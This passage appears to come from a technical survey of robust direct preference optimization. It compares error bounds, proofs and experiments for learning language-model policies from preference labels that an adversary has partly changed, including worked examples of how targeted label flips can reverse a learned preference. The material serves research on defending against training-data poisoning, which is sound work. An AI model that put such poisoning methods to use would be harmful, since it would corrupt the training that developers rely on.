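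Trimming works best when honest labels clearly outnumber changed ones in every part of the data. If all 1,000 pairs test the same feature, the adversary leaves 800 labels for A and 200 for B. Dropping the least likely 10% removes 100 labels for B, and the remaining 800 for A and 100 for B give a margin of 2.08, close to the true 2.20. If only 100 pairs test the feature and 80 of their labels have changed, the least likely labels among them are the 10 for A, which are all honest. Trimming also distorts clean data. With 900 labels for A and 100 for B, it would remove every label for B, and only the limit on the parameters would keep the margin finite.

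Because the adversary can also alter responses, the learner first needs an estimate of how the features vary that a few extreme pairs cannot distort. It uses this estimate to rescale the features, then removes pairs that still look extreme. When the data cover some feature directions poorly, Mandal and colleagues also judge each policy pessimistically, using the least favourable reward function that fits the data nearly as well as the best-fitting one.

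The remaining error depends on how well the data cover the feature space. The last two columns show how this error grows with α when all other factors are set to one.

| Coverage assumption | Order of the floor | α = 1% | α = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform coverage: pairs vary in every direction | α^(1−o(1)) | 0.086 | 0.002 |
| Bounded generalized coverage ratio: data cover the target policy's average features well | √α | 0.10 | 0.01 |
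| Low relative condition number: data vary wherever the target policy differs from a policy that generated them | α^(1/4) | 0.32 | 0.10 |

The exponent 1 − o(1) means that the floor, whose exact form is α · exp(√ln(1/α)), is nearly proportional to α. To halve the floor, α has to fall by a factor of four under the second assumption and 16 under the third. These two assumptions are not directly comparable, and the result for the second also uses a version of the third.

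The other factors in the bounds are large. The √α floor, for example, grows with the number of features d as d^(3/2). With 100 features and one response per prompt, rewards can reach 10. Even if the unspecified constants are set to one, the bound drops below 10 only when α is under 0.01%. The algorithm for the α^(1/4) floor would need to solve a robust reinforcement learning problem on the order of d⁵/α³ times, or 10^16 times for 100 features and α = 1%. Mandal and colleagues report only preliminary simulations in a grid world and leave language models to future work.

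### An error in the proof and its correction

Zhou and colleagues found a mistake in the 2024 version of the proof for uniform coverage. The proof needs a lower bound on the curvature of the logistic loss, but it used ¼, which is the curvature's maximum value. The correct lower bound is γ, the same constant as in the rDPO bounds, so the result should have contained a factor of 1/γ.

The omission matters most when margins can be large. If they can reach 10, γ is about 5,500 times smaller than ¼.

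The July 2026 revision reverses the inequality and adds a factor of exp(2L) to the theorem, where L bounds the length of the feature vectors. This answers the objection, but the new step seems to need a further condition, because it assumes that the margin θ · x is at most L in absolute value. That holds if the parameter vector θ has length at most one, but the algorithm and the reward model allow a length of √d for single responses. With 100 features, margins could then reach 10L, and the factor would have to be about exp(10L). The floor would still be nearly proportional to α, but its constant could be far larger than the theorem's. The table of results at the start of the paper also omits the exponential factor for uniform coverage.

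### Bounds when only labels change

Zhou and colleagues show that trimming is unnecessary if the adversary can change only labels. Their theorems cover ordinary logistic regression without random flips and its rDPO version with them. For log-linear policies, the floor is of order α/(γξ) under uniform coverage and √α/γ under weaker coverage, leaving out factors such as κ. The quantity ξ is the smallest variance of the feature differences in any direction.

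The first floor follows from how far corrupted labels can move the gradient. With uncorrupted labels, the average gradient at the true parameters is close to zero. If feature differences have length at most one, changing one of n labels moves the average by at most 1/n, so αn changes move it by at most α. The curvature is at least γξ in every direction, so the minimum moves by at most α/(γξ). In the first example, only a tenth of the pairs test the feature, so ξ is at most 0.1 and α/ξ is at least 1, which is consistent with a complete reversal.

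The second floor measures the average error over the training pairs instead of the error in the worst direction. In the same example, the adversary shifts the win probability by 0.8 on a tenth of the pairs. The root mean square of this shift over all pairs is 0.8 × √0.1 = 0.25, compared with √α = 0.32. A policy that follows every changed label has an error of order √α rather than α because squaring gives more weight to a few large errors.

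Under the relative condition number assumption, Zhou and colleagues obtain √α, compared with α^(1/4) for Mandal and colleagues. When α is 1%, these are 0.10 and 0.32. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their problem is easier because the responses stay intact. They also compare their result for uniform coverage with earlier work on trimmed logistic regression, which had a floor of order α ln(1/α). Plain maximum likelihood removes the logarithm. Even without trimming, a single label has limited influence on the logistic loss because its gradient weight never exceeds one.

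The protection therefore comes from each label's limited influence, not from the rDPO correction, which increases that influence whenever the assumed flip rate is above zero.

It is partly an open question whether these floors can be lowered. The table with different numbers of pairs shows that an error proportional to α/s is unavoidable when each pair tests one feature. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that α/ξ is the best possible rate for the loss in reward under uniform coverage. For weaker coverage, the known lower bound is of order α, which leaves a gap between α and √α.

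*Square χPO* gives an error bound with a floor of order √α under Huber corruption, for the same policy classes and with the same coverage condition as its bound for random flips. Its squared loss limits how much a single label can add to the total loss, while the DPO loss for one label is unbounded. But the floor also has the same factor of e^(2R). If the maximum reward R is 2.2 and all other factors are set to one, the bound is below R only if α is under 0.07%.

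The paper also suggests that the floor could be improved to order α. This is plausible because Huber corruption moves each pair's win probability by at most α, so it cannot concentrate its effect on a tenth of the pairs as an adversary who has seen the data can.

### Corruption before and after random flips

Random flips and adversarial corruption can occur in the same dataset, and their order matters. Suppose annotators' devices flip labels at random to protect privacy. A dishonest annotator changes a label before the random flip, whereas someone who tampers with the stored dataset changes it afterwards. Corruption also comes after the random flips when annotators mislabel by accident and someone later tampers with the data.

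In both cases the learner applies the rDPO correction for the random flips. At ε = 0.2, a recorded label for A counts 4/3 towards A, and one for B counts −1/3. Suppose the adversary turns one label for A into a label for B.

- Before the flips: the false label still passes through the random flip. A true choice of A contributes 1 to A's corrected total on average, and a choice of B contributes 0, so the change costs A one label.
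- After the flips: the adversary sets the recorded label directly. A's corrected total falls from 4/3 to −1/3, a loss of 5/3, which equals 1/(1 − 2ε).

In the worked example with 1,000 comparisons, 50 such changes reduce the estimate of A's win probability from 0.9 to 0.85 if they come before the flips, and to 0.82 if they come after. The margin falls from 2.20 to 1.73 in the first case and to 1.49 in the second.

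The factor 1/(1 − 2ε) appears in the theorems of Zhou and colleagues in the same way. It multiplies the sampling error in both orders, but it multiplies the corruption only when corruption comes last:

| Setting | Corruption before flips | Corruption after flips |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, uniform coverage | α | α/(1 − 2ε) |
| Zhou and colleagues, weaker coverage | √α | √α/(1 − 2ε) |
| *Square χPO*, Huber corruption | √α | √(α/(1 − 2ε)) |

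At a flip rate of 40%, the factor is 5, so under uniform coverage, corruption of 1% after the flips can do as much damage as corruption of 5% before them.

These upper bounds do not by themselves prove that the second order is harder, but the example with 100 pairs does show a real difference. Without flips, the adversary has to change 80 labels to make a clean win probability of 0.9 look like 0.1. Random flips at 20% bring the two cases closer together, to 74 and 26 labels for A, so an adversary who acts afterwards needs only 48 changes. The ratio of 80 to 48 is again 1/(1 − 2ε).

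Zhou and colleagues conjecture that the full factor is unavoidable under uniform coverage. They think its square root may be achievable under weaker coverage. *Square χPO* achieves the square root, but only for the weaker Huber corruption.

### The GPT-2 experiment

Zhou and colleagues also compared the two orders with gpt2-large. They used GPT-4o to write 1,697 pairs of answers to questions about personal finance, in which the low-risk answer was always preferred. They trained the model with rDPO on flipped and corrupted labels, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model compared its answers with those of the starting model. The table gives the average win rates and standard deviations over five seeds.

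| Random flip rate | α | Corruption before flips | Corruption after flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 10% | 69.6 ± 5.1 | 65.4 ± 5.0 |
| 38% | 10% | 64.4 ± 2.8 | 58.6 ± 2.6 |

The results are in the predicted order, and the difference grows with the flip rate. At a 27% flip rate, however, the 4.2-point difference is small compared with the variation between seeds.

The experiment also had no adversary. A random 10% of the labels received the wrong value, so the data followed the random-flip model with a somewhat higher flip rate. Corrupting labels before the flips gave total error rates of about 32% and 40%, because some flips restored the right label. Corrupting them afterwards gave 34% and 44%. The comparison therefore shows that rDPO does worse when there are more random errors than it corrects for, which follows from the theory even without an adversary. Testing the separation would require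 an adversary who chooses the labels after seeing the data.

### Treating wrong labels as outliers

Some estimators treat wrong labels as outliers, meaning observations that do not follow the model. One standard approach adds a separate error term δ to the margin z of each label and a penalty λ|δ| to the loss, with λ between 0 and 1. Most of these terms stay at zero, but when a label contradicts the policy, a positive δ can reduce the total loss by raising that label's margin. With each δ optimized, the gradient weight of a label is the smaller of σ(−z) and λ. For example, if λ = 0.3, a label at z = −5 has weight 0.3 instead of 0.99.

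This limits the influence of each label without requiring a flip rate, but it changes the optimal margin. For a pair with p = 0.9 and λ = 0.3, the margin is 3.37 on clean labels, because the method treats part of the genuine support for B as error. With 20% random flips, the margin is 2.14, close to the true 2.20 by the same coincidence as with Dr. DPO. Against the adversary who leaves 10 labels for A and 90 for B, the method learns a margin of −3.37, because changed labels are the majority on that feature and the honest labels for A look like outliers.

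Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) developed R3M, an outlier-based method for reward models, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*. Zhou and colleagues point out that the paper assumes a specific kind of corruption and bounds the reward model's error, but not the resulting policy's performance.

### Removing the most influential pairs

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, limit how much any K label changes could affect the training of log-linear policies, rather than trying to find the changed labels. The learner has to supply K, an upper limit on the number of labels the adversary can change.

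Their defence relies on how a label flip changes the DPO gradient. The two possible labels give gradients in opposite directions, with weights σ(−z) and σ(z) that add up to one, so a flip changes the pair's gradient by β times its feature difference. The size of this change is the pair's impact score. It depends on neither the current parameters nor the label, so the learner can compute it before training, even from corrupted data.

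Trim-K removes the K pairs with the highest scores and trains on the rest. Soft-Trim-K keeps all pairs but gives those with high scores less weight. The scores do not depend on the labels, so changing labels cannot affect which pairs Trim-K removes.

Yang and colleagues bound the difference between the Trim-K gradient on corrupted labels and the plain DPO gradient on all the clean labels. The bound has two parts, the bias from leaving pairs out and the effect of any flips among the N − K pairs that remain. If δ(K) is the highest remaining score, the second part is at most Kδ(K)/(N − K). Dividing the whole bound by the curvature of the loss limits the difference between the learned parameters. This holds whichever K labels are corrupted and for any number of training steps, provided training stays within a bounded region and the remaining pairs still cover every direction in which the parameters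 move.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 pairs have a score of 2, the others have a score of 0.5, and K is 100. Without a defence, the adversary can move the average gradient by at most 100 × 2/1,000 = 0.2. After trimming, flips among the remaining 900 pairs can move it by at most 100 × 0.5/900 = 0.056. But removing the 100 pairs can also move the gradient, by up to 0.25 according to the paper's explicit bound. Trimming has the lower worst-case bound only if this shift is below 0.144, which depends on how similar the removed pairs are to the rest.

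With the explicit bound on that bias, the total for Trim-K is always larger than the worst case for plain DPO, because it includes the combined scores of the removed pairs plus other terms. The theorem therefore does not prove that trimming is better than doing nothing, and Yang and colleagues state that it does not rank the methods. If all scores are equal, trimming has no advantage, since it removes an arbitrary set of pairs and the adversary's flips then make up a larger share of the pairs that remain.

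In their experiments on the SHP, helpful-harmless and UltraFeedback datasets, hard trimming was most useful when flips fell mainly on high-impact pairs, while soft trimming kept more of the clean information. A quadratic penalty on the parameters reduced the effect of the flips in some cases but moved the policy away from what plain DPO would learn from clean data.

The bounds of Zhou and colleagues already covered flips of any choice of αn labels. Yang and colleagues nevertheless describe their own methods as the first robust versions of DPO for strategically chosen flips, and list Zhou and colleagues' work among studies that mainly address random noise or shifts in the data. Trim-K is new in that it defends by changing which pairs the policy learns from.

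Trimming cannot remove the floor in the first example. If the 100 pairs that test the feature have the highest scores, Trim-K discards all of them and its margin stays at zero. That is an error of 2.20 whether the true margin is 2.20 or −2.20. No method that uses only these labels can guarantee a smaller error.
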